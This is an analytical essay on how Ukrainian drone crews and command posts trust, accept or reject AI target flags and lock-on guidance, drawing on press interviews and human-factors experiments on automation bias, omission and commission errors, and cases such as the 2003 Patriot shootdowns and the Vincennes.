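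The commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, has also warned that AI can make mistakes. He said this in August 2025, in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine must constantly prepare for war with Russia*, while discussing advanced weapons in general, including air defence. Hubina reports in *Ukraine testing aerial platforms to evacuate wounded soldiers* that he called target detection and guidance systems a very promising area in the same interview. The Kyiv Independent repeats the warning without that praise in an article about drone autonomy, which makes it sound more specific to drones than it was. The warning shows that the high command publicly admits the problem, but it isn't evidence about what drone crews think.

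### Guidance after a lock

Pilots can judge a lock more easily than a label because they usually find out whether the drone hit. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025), a 58th brigade pilot with the call sign Mex described a hit on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the AI guidance.

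Mex was praising the lock. He didn't say that the software had found the tank, or that he would have believed it if it had. But his guidance does use some recognition. He said it has learned what cars and motorcycles look like, and if he sets a mark from two or three kilometres away, it adjusts to the car. (At 2.5 kilometres, a four-metre car fills about one pixel of a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree view, so his drone probably has a zoom lens, or he meant something else by the distance.) The adjustment must help when a pilot's mark is slightly off. But if two vehicles are close together, the software could presumably lock onto the wrong one, so a pilot who trusts this kind of lock is also trusting recognition a little.

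Other pilots are less impressed. Bohdan, of the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that handles moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for about $70, says his software solves part of this problem by recognising the target as it passes through shadow or tree cover instead of following a fixed set of pixels. He told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent, a result he called preliminary. Even if independently confirmed, the figure would measure only how often drones reached the objects their pilots had selected, and some of those could have been wrecks.

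Many units counter jamming with fibre-optic drones instead of AI targeting. These drones trail a thin glass cable that carries video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming can't cut the link. Vitaliy Goncharuk, head of the company A19Lab and former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual cases. CEPA also says the simpler fibre-optic drones dominate the battlefield while crews wait for better AI.

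This preference is good evidence of what crews think of locks, but not of what they think of flags. A lock and a cable both get a drone through jamming, and crews who had tried both often found the cable more dependable. Those crews could still welcome software that flags vehicles in the cable's video feed. The cable also gives the pilot live video until impact, so a pilot who notices a mistake can still turn the drone away, although nobody quoted here gives that as a reason for choosing it.

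Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the training organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. Units generally avoid it at the front, where precision matters more and a mistake could hit their own side. If a radar stays in the same field for a week, planners also have time to identify it themselves, so the software only has to find it again.

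### Delta as a whole

Soldiers speak most warmly about Delta, the data system. A commander with the call sign Pyrotechnician, whose command post Méheut and Konovalova visited, remembered long radio exchanges and said that now "you open the maps and you can see who is where". His unit once found a hidden Russian artillery crew by using Delta to combine sightings that meant little separately.

Delta passes on and combines reports, many of them written by people, and trust in it took years to develop. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told reporters that the army long resisted Delta and clung to paper maps and radios. In 2022 he used it to find weak points in the Russian columns approaching Kyiv, and within days Ukrainian troops were attacking them. An officer who trusts Delta because of that history has no particular reason to trust the frames that Avengers now draws inside it.

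An officer with the call sign Crow said AI helped find targets quickly at a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, where he and other Ukrainian drone operators overwhelmed allied formations in simulated attacks. "It was like a carnival for us," he said, describing how military vehicles, each a click away from destruction, kept appearing on Delta.

Crow's account is evidence of speed, but he gives no counts of correct flags, false flags or misses. Someone could have counted them, because umpires at an exercise can find out where every vehicle was. The allied units may also have hidden less carefully than Russians who have spent years under drones, and attacking a wrong target in a simulation harms nobody, so a crew could reasonably accept flags faster there than near Pokrovsk.

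### How trust forms

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. People base this trust on three kinds of information: what the tool has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers meant it to do (purpose). Trust is well calibrated when it matches the tool's real abilities.

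The most obvious source of trust for a drone crew is how well the tool performs. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a system's bad behaviour affected trust more than its good behaviour did, and people who first met an unreliable system trusted and used it less even after it improved. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the drone software company Twist Robotics, described a similar pattern in Ukraine to Euromaidan Press. He said AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June. By his account, another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, units configured them badly, and soldiers concluded that guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk sells competing products, so he has a motive to blame the kits.

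If he is right, one maker's kits damaged trust in other makers' products. In the experiments, by contrast, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce trust in similar but independent ones. But participants could see which controller had failed, whereas a soldier who has only heard that "AI guidance" missed a truck can't tell whether the fault lay with the software, the camera or the person who installed it.

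Crews can recover from a bad start more easily with tools that flag targets than with tools that lock onto them. Lee and See point out that people can watch a tool that marks targets without relying on it. A sceptical analyst can leave the boxes on, search the video as before and notice after a month that the boxes are usually right. A pilot can only judge a lock by using it, typically on a drone that won't come back. A unit that gave up on locks in June 2024 would have learned about later versions only by using drones to test them or by asking another unit.

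Asking other units about a tool can also mislead a crew. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour understating the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A neighbouring unit's praise could plausibly do the same. Its advice may also be accurate only for its own area. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best on flat, open ground and poorly in hills and forests, so a recommendation from a unit on the steppe may not be much use in the woods north of Kharkiv.

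Trust also lags behind changes in the tool. In some of the experiments, a fault reduced trust most at first, and the effect then faded roughly exponentially. If trust initially drops by D, the part of the drop remaining after t flights would be D × e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a slower recovery. Nobody seems to have measured τ for drone crews, but if τ were ten flights, about 37 percent of the drop would remain after ten flights. When a fault persists, trust keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it.

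A software update can make this adjustment outdated. If a maker retrains its model on wet autumn footage and the puddle errors stop, the crew may keep dismissing flags after rain for weeks, because nothing on the screen shows that the fault is gone. An update may also introduce a new fault, and the crew may accept bad flags because the previous version worked well for two months. A change of season can have the same effect even without an update. Pavlo Horiachev, an instructor with Dignitas Ukraine, warns that a model trained in summer may fail in winter and says that reliable military equipment takes at least a year to develop.

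Understanding how the tool works can make up for some of this. Lee and See report that a small, unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will use a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that the software mistakes puddles for vehicles can check any "vehicle" on a wet track more carefully and accept one on a dry road more readily. So Volkov's list of errors may be a sign that his unit has learned when to use the software, as well as a reason to doubt it.

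A crew's beliefs about what a tool is for matter most before the crew has much experience with it. An officer who doesn't know that Avengers looks mainly for vehicles may assume that a screen without frames means there are no infantry. Beliefs about the makers' motives matter too. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones, and a crew that has paid for a useless upgrade will probably suspect the same.

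Software makers can only correct errors they hear about. LB.ua (2026) reports that makers often say soldiers are reluctant to share data because they aren't sure they are authorised to. This is worry about the rules rather than distrust of the software, but it could still leave makers without footage of the software's errors.

### Why silly errors cost more trust than misses

A crew can notice a false alert more easily than a missed target. Suppose that 20 Russian vehicles are visible on a unit's video during a shift. The software flags 14 of them, in line with the ministry's claim of 70 percent, and also labels a puddle as a truck. Everyone in the command post can see the mislabeled puddle, but they won't know about the six missed vehicles unless someone spots them. By the end of the shift, the crew remembers the puddle, although the misses may have mattered far more.

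The puddle error damages trust because the person would have got it right unaided. In each of 40 rounds in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received an automated recommendation, answered again and then rated their trust. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than correct ones did. They lowered it slightly more when the participant's first answer had been right, though the researchers call this difference marginal. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found that the failures of a fault-diagnosis aid affected people's trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

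Operators do notice some of the software's misses. If it draws no box around a tank in an open field, the operator will think less of it for that too. But the misses they notice are mostly of targets that are easy to see. They are least likely to learn that it missed a howitzer under netting, the kind of target they most needed help finding.

Developers can therefore make their software more popular with a change that causes it to miss more vehicles. If they raise the threshold for showing a box, the software stops flagging the puddle but might flag only 11 of the 20 vehicles. Crews see fewer false alerts and stop joking about them, so trust may well rise. A developer who judged the update by soldiers' complaints could easily mistake it for an improvement.

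### What crews say and what they do

Crews who distrust AI may still be prone to automation bias. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and workload, time and effort can lead people to rely on a tool more or less than they trust it. A duty officer with thirty feeds may doubt the software and still publish what it flags because there is no time to check. A pilot may also trust a tool but have no time to switch it on.

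Volkov says the technology isn't ready, yet according to CEPA his unit's immediate advantage comes from a new drone with AI-enabled targeting. He can reasonably doubt the technology and still use it if the drone is better than the alternatives and his operators catch its errors, but his doubts alone don't show that the operators catch them.

People can also distrust software to make strike decisions while relying on it to direct their attention. An officer who refuses to let a machine choose whom to attack may still look only at feeds where a frame has appeared. That officer could reject every false flag and still miss whatever the software missed. Other work can involve heavy reliance too. Bondar's study for CSIS credits AI with replacing 99 percent of human labour in a list of tasks that ends with sound and text analysis for intelligence. The figure probably covers only that last task,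 since people still classified most drone video. Even so, the armed forces that told Bondar they didn't trust the technology had handed nearly all of one job to it.

American surveys suggest the same. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers may endorse systems they don't trust, and PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* describes research on why members of the US public do the same. But approving a technology in a questionnaire differs from accepting a particular target alert. Some questions are also very general. The trust battery in *What is Human in Judgment?* included the statement "artificial intelligence is exciting", and whether an analyst agrees with that may not affect how he treats an alert.

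People who say they distrust AI tools may sometimes act on that distrust. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) highlights an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found algorithm aversion in decisions made with a replica targeting system. Ukrainian crews could be similarly cautious, but interviews can't establish whether they are.

The choice of interviewees makes it harder to judge how much crews trust the tools. Volkov, Pyrotechnician and Syrskyi are commanders, so when Volkov says that operators have to double-check, he may be describing what they do or what he expects of them. Mex and Bohdan are pilots, but their remarks mostly concern guidance. Azhnyuk and Sakharchuk have products to sell. Official policy is also that a human decides, so serving soldiers take less risk in telling a reporter that they don't fully trust the software than in admitting that they usually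 approve whatever it highlights.

This testimony doesn't include the video analysts who see flags all day. Nobody seems to have published detailed interviews with them about accepting and rejecting flags, or a survey of how far Ukrainian operators trust each tool. The nearest equivalents are again American. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but the survey covered AI for strategic-level decisions. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), service members considered working with AI in a hypothetical war, and their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Ukrainian analysts could answer from experience, including what happened when a tool was wrong.

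## What experiments show about accepting and rejecting machine advice

The experiment closest to a targeting decision is *What is Human in Judgment?*, in which Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared military cadets with civilians. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory West Point course to take part, and 236 finished the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The 702 civilians, who were all 25 or younger and had attended university, came from a larger 2022 survey.

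Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.

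Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) or a person (6.1 percent) mattered much less. The "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on its accuracy. The researchers treat their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. A drone operator is in much the same position as the cadets when a manufacturer says its software is thoroughly tested.

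### What the percentages count

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the analysed trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These are shares of all the analysed trials, not just those with wrong advice, so 3.9 percent is not a cadet's chance of accepting a wrong flag.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
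| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | The same rounds |
| Adjusted probability of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice, 870 in both groups together |

The analysis leaves out the harder rounds, where cadets couldn't see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds should have had AI advice. The actual count of 516 is close to this, which suggests that it includes rounds where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. If those rounds made up half the total, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 7.8 percent. This is close to the adjusted 8.3 percent, which comes from a regression restricted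 to wrong advice.

Even 8.3 percent may understate how often wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer, because some of the wrong advice agreed with a wrong first answer. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they gave way in 20 of those cases, or 10 percent. They probably did worse in those rounds, where they had less time and less to look at, which would make the true figure higher.

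The 44.4 percent is harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about 258 rounds and cadets "rejected" it in 229, they turned down 89 percent of correct advice, which is difficult to believe. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it. The paper describes selecting cases where the advice contradicted the participant, but with two possible answers and advice that was right about half the time, that selection should have left roughly half as many trials. On the same assumption about accuracy, correct advice contradicted a wrong answer about 59 times and cadets accepted it about 29 times, so they would have rejected about half of the correct advice that could have helped them.

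These are reconstructions from published totals, and the researchers' data could settle the matter quickly. Until then, the paper's conclusion that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice seems weakly supported. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answers.

The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice looks more reliable. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were only about 40 percent of the civilians' odds, even after the regression adjusted for practice accuracy. That adjustment matters because the civilians were right in only 52 percent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

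It is less clear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may have helped, but concede that they can't prove it. In their regression, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets also differ from other students in who applies to West Point and who gets in, and they took the test three years later, after many people had become familiar with AI mistakes through ChatGPT.

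### Knowing a little about AI

The civilians were a small part of the sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

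Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. Someone who knows nothing about AI may be wary of it, while someone who knows a little may trust it without knowing where it fails. The result suggests this pattern but doesn't establish it, because the people who switched included those who accepted a useful correction as well as those who accepted a mistake. Automation bias therefore may not be highest where switching is highest.

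Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. The most accurate group also paid more attention to the description of the AI, changing their answers about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in testing.

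Knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the cadet comparison, so it would be unwise to use it to identify the crews most at risk. A drone operator who has taken a two-day course on recognition software could still conceivably accept more flags than either a complete novice or an engineer. That would be a reason to make courses longer, or at least to spend more of them on the software's failures.

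### When the software stays silent

A cadet always had an aircraft on the screen and had to identify it, so the experiment couldn't produce omission errors. The best evidence on those is an older experiment that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. She describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when gauges went into a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

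The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65 percent). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Despite these errors, the group with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the group without it, because the aid helped with the many events that it announced correctly. So a command post that turned off the flags would probably find fewer vehicles in total, even if its analysts became better at noticing the ones that the software misses.

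The aid gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, but the students' average guess was about 82 percent. Even though they underestimated the aid, they followed most of its wrong instructions. This fits the suspicion that Ukrainian operators who call the technology unready may accept its flags anyway. Distrust did seem to help a little, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds.

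Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related test with airline pilots instead of students. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

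Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots flying with automated cockpits and found that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots often falsely "remembered" seeing the signs they would have expected to see. An officer who accepted a false alert might likewise recall tracks or a gun barrel that weren't in the video, without meaning to deceive. An interview about a past strike is therefore a poor way to find out whether anybody made an independent check, and a recording of what was on the screen would be much better.

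### Finding camouflaged soldiers

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) used a task closer to watching drone video, since a soldier under a tree is much harder to recognise than a gauge in a red zone. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

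The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when this wasn't warranted.

That last result complicates the case for telling crews about the software's weaknesses. An operator who hears about the puddle errors may check wet tracks more carefully, but may also conclude that the other flags are fine. A test would have to measure both whether operators reject more false flags after the explanation and whether they use the tool more.

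Two smaller experiments are relevant to what the software should display. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with units that could attack them. Sometimes the software only organised the information, and sometimes it recommended a decision. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When it was less reliable, its errors reduced accuracy in both cases.

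A list that ranks targets for attack is closer to a decision than a plain "vehicle" box, which is closer to information. If the purple boxes in the Azov corps's strike footage advise the pilot which vehicle to hit, the experiment gives some reason to expect worse results when the boxes are wrong. The study was small and tested a different task, so it can't be used to estimate how much worse.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that checks whether a soldier is friendly by sending an electronic query to his equipment. If it receives no reply, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder. The researchers gave 24 people a simulated shooting task and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those people matched their reliance on the aid to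 its reliability better than the others did.

Ukrainian units may have a similar problem with friendly positions. If the software draws a blue frame only where somebody has entered a Ukrainian unit on the map, a vehicle without a frame isn't necessarily Russian. Wang and colleagues' result suggests telling officers how often an unmarked vehicle turns out to be friendly, but a command post would first have to collect the data.

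### Why a reliable tool can let more errors through

A tool's good record can make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied.

The likely reason is complacency, since people check less when they rarely find errors. Analysts get regular reminders to check when a tool's accuracy keeps changing. Even an analyst who checks may see what the label led them to expect, or notice a discrepancy and decide that the software is right.

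The cadet study's authors take the finding to mean that more accurate tools make automation bias more likely. That goes somewhat beyond a comparison of steady tools with variable ones. It also doesn't follow that an accurate tool causes more mistakes in total. The number of wrong flags that people accept is

N × (1 − p) × a,

where N is the number of flags, p is the share that are correct, and a is the chance that a person accepts a wrong one. Suppose that a poor tool produces 1,000 flags, of which 80 percent are correct, and its users accept 20 percent of the wrong ones. They act on 200 × 0.2 = 40 false targets. A better tool also produces 1,000 flags, 98 percent of them correct, and its complacent users accept 70 percent of the wrong ones. They act on 20 × 0.7 = 14.

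With these invented figures, users miss a much larger share of the better tool's errors, but it still causes about a third as many wrong attacks. It would cause more than the poor tool only if users of the poor tool caught more than nine in ten of its errors. Still, a crew that knows its software is excellent has no reason to think a particular odd-looking flag is safe, since the few remaining errors are the ones the crew is most likely to miss.

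### The Patriot and the Vincennes

People often cite two military disasters as examples of relying too much and too little on machines. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified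 the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

The crew committed a commission error, but it would be unfair to blame their psychology alone. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If an army trains soldiers to trust a classification more than its accuracy warrants, a soldier who does so is following procedure. *What is Human in Judgment?* draws the same distinction and holds the organisation responsible for such errors. A Ukrainian unit that told its pilots to approve every box above a certain score would create the same problem.

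On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The case is less straightforward than it usually appears, but *What is Human in Judgment?* presents it as algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

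The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that recorded Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a transponder signal of a kind that airliners use. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending toward the ship, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

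The system held the correct data, but the crew misread or misreported it while expecting an attack. This is the opposite of the Patriot failure in that the machine's information was right and the people were wrong. It is weak evidence for algorithm aversion, though, because the system didn't give the crew the answer "airliner" to reject.

A general instruction to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have helped the *Vincennes*, whose crew needed to look again at what the system was showing. In both cases, the useful question was specific, such as whether the aircraft was climbing or whether a missing reply meant an enemy. A duty officer might similarly ask whether the vehicle has moved since yesterday, or whether any Ukrainian unit has reported being on that road.

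### Would Ukrainian crews behave the same way?

The cadets formed an opinion before they saw the advice, so wrong advice had to change their minds. An officer watching live video usually sees the shape and the box around it at the same time, and may never form a separate opinion. This probably makes Ukrainian officers more likely than the cadets to accept a wrong flag.

Skitka's students are the better comparison here because they received the aid's instructions before they had looked at the gauges. They followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, but that figure doesn't transfer directly to drone crews either. The gauges were always right and easy to read, so a student who looked would have known that the instruction was wrong, whereas an officer who looks at a grey smudge on a thermal camera may learn very little. Deferring to software can be reasonable when your own view is poor, so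 crews might accept more wrong flags than the students did without being more biased.

The participants also risked nothing. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft went on to the next one, while a Ukrainian drone pilot who misidentifies a target could kill soldiers from a neighbouring unit. Letting a real Russian vehicle pass can also get Ukrainians killed, so pilots have reasons both to strike and to hold back. Mosier and colleagues found that making the pilots in their experiment accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

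Cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey and received no feedback during the test, so they had little chance to become complacent or to learn when the AI was wrong. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which would be a very poor rate for software in daily use. Ukrainian crews may see flags for months and find out whether some of them were correct. They could become better at spotting particular errors but also less attentive to flags that look ordinary.

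The gap between omission error rates of 41 and 3 percent probably exaggerates what Ukrainian analysts lose by having the software. The 3 percent came from people watching a few gauges, and nobody can search thirty video feeds that thoroughly. An analyst without flags might miss most of the hidden howitzers anyway. But analysts, like the people in the experiment, probably search less where they expect the software to search for them.

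Some soldiers may also accept too many alerts while others reject too many. The Israeli personnel who showed algorithm aversion were using a replica targeting system, which is closer to command post work than identifying aircraft shapes in a survey. So it isn't safe to assume that Ukrainian crews mostly accept too many alerts. A unit might accept nearly every "tank" flag and dismiss nearly every "person" flag, and an average over both would hide two serious problems.

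### Training and judging first

Skitka's group also tested ways to reduce these errors. In this experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told a second group that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

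Only the training about errors clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those ordered to verify. The on-screen reminder had no effect, and neither did a second crew member, who had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report in the published version that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

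An order to double-check made no significant difference to the students, which is discouraging for a commander who relies on such orders, although Volkov's operators may well double-check as he expects. A navigator beside the pilot isn't a reliable safeguard either if the navigator is busy with the map. Even the trained students followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, minutes after learning about the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit of training would last for a week.

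In the experiment, both people watched the same instruments with the same aid, so the second person had no new evidence to offer. The second person might do better with a different job. A reconnaissance crew that examined the vehicle from another angle, without knowing how the software labeled it, would provide new evidence.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in a review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the software's output and verify it independently. They also find that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or take too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. The explanations in the camouflage studies had a similar effect. A heat map showing which pixels led the software to label an object a tank could easily reassure a tired analyst without helping them see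 that the object is a woodpile.

The most obvious way to make people verify independently is to ask them to judge first. When an alert appears, the screen could show the officer the image without a label, and the officer could classify the object before seeing the software's classification. The officer would still know that the software had detected something, but not whether it had labelled it a truck or a tank. If the two classifications differed, the officer would have a reason to call the reconnaissance crew.

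The cadet study can't show how well it works to judge before seeing the advice, because every participant did so. Judging first may also have a drawback, since *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) discusses findings that people under-use automated aids when the advice arrives only after they have decided. Someone who has already called an object a haystack may stick with that judgment even when the software correctly identifies an armoured carrier.

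Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences. A unit might gladly give up some correct flags to avoid wrongly striking a vehicle deep behind Russian lines that may be full of civilians, but it might not do so when an armoured column is approaching a Ukrainian trench. The extra few seconds would also matter more to a pilot than to an officer in a command post, because the drone might pass the target.

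Judging first also doesn't help with vehicles the software never flags, since no alert prompts anyone to judge them. A unit could give one analyst a few feeds without boxes and compare the analyst's findings with the software's. Researchers don't seem to have tested this with drone video, but it would make the analyst less dependent on the boxes for at least part of a shift and give the unit a rough count of the vehicles the software missed.

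## False alarms, missed targets and alert fatigue

The Ministry of Defence has said how much Russian equipment its Avengers software finds, but not how often the software is wrong. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024) reported that deputy minister Kateryna Chernohorenko announced on 23 September 2024 that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week.

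In 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine repeated the claim that the model detects 70 percent of equipment and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. UNITED24 Media dates both figures to 2025, when officials presented them at a conference in London, which the ministry covered in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. The ministry says it keeps training the model on new footage, so either a year of training didn't raise the share or the ministry is still quoting an old test. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* also broadens the claim to 70 percent of "all enemy targets", which would include soldiers on foot. That may be loose wording, since soldiers are much smaller and easier to hide than trucks. DroneXL (2026) points out that nobody outside the system has audited any of these numbers.

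None of these statements includes a false-alarm rate, although the ministry could probably calculate one. To calculate that the software found 70 percent of the equipment, someone must have known how much equipment the test footage contained. The same footage would show how often the software flagged something that wasn't there. The ministry also has the staff to check this, since a team of specialists continuously labels new video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*.

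The closest thing to a published error rate comes from a company that trained its own model on the Avengers Labs footage. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which retells a New York Times report, quotes the company's head as saying the model had under 5 percent "false triggers" in training. UNIAN uses this term for both false detections and missed targets, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* translates it as "false signals", which sounds like false alarms only. Neither article explains what the 5 percent is a share of, and the figure is for that company's model, not the software running in Vezha.

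### From 12,000 a week to one analyst's screen

Twelve thousand detections a week is about 71 an hour (12,000 ÷ 168) across the whole force. A handful of people could look at that many pictures, but the average is a poor guide to how many alerts any one analyst sees.

It isn't clear what the ministry counted. At that rate, the software would detect 624,000 pieces of equipment a year, far more than Russia has at the front, so the total must include many repeat sightings of the same vehicles, many false flags, or both. If the ministry counted only flags that a person had accepted, analysts also had to look at the flags they rejected.

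A quiet sector may produce no flags all night, while a Russian assault may produce dozens in a few minutes. Several people can also watch the same Vezha stream, so one flag may appear in three command posts.

An analyst with thirty feeds, like the operator Andreasen describes, might get about 15 flags an hour, or one every four minutes. This rough estimate assumes that a stream lasts two hours and that the 2024 count of 12,000 detections a week still held in 2025, when the ministry counted 50,000 streams a month, or about 11,500 a week. That would be roughly one detection per stream. The rate seems manageable, but the length of a stream is a guess, and the ministry now counts more than 100,000 streams a month.

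### How many flags are right

The analyst's work depends heavily on the share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value. This share depends on both the software and how common vehicles are in the video. Everything in the following example is invented except the 70 percent figure.

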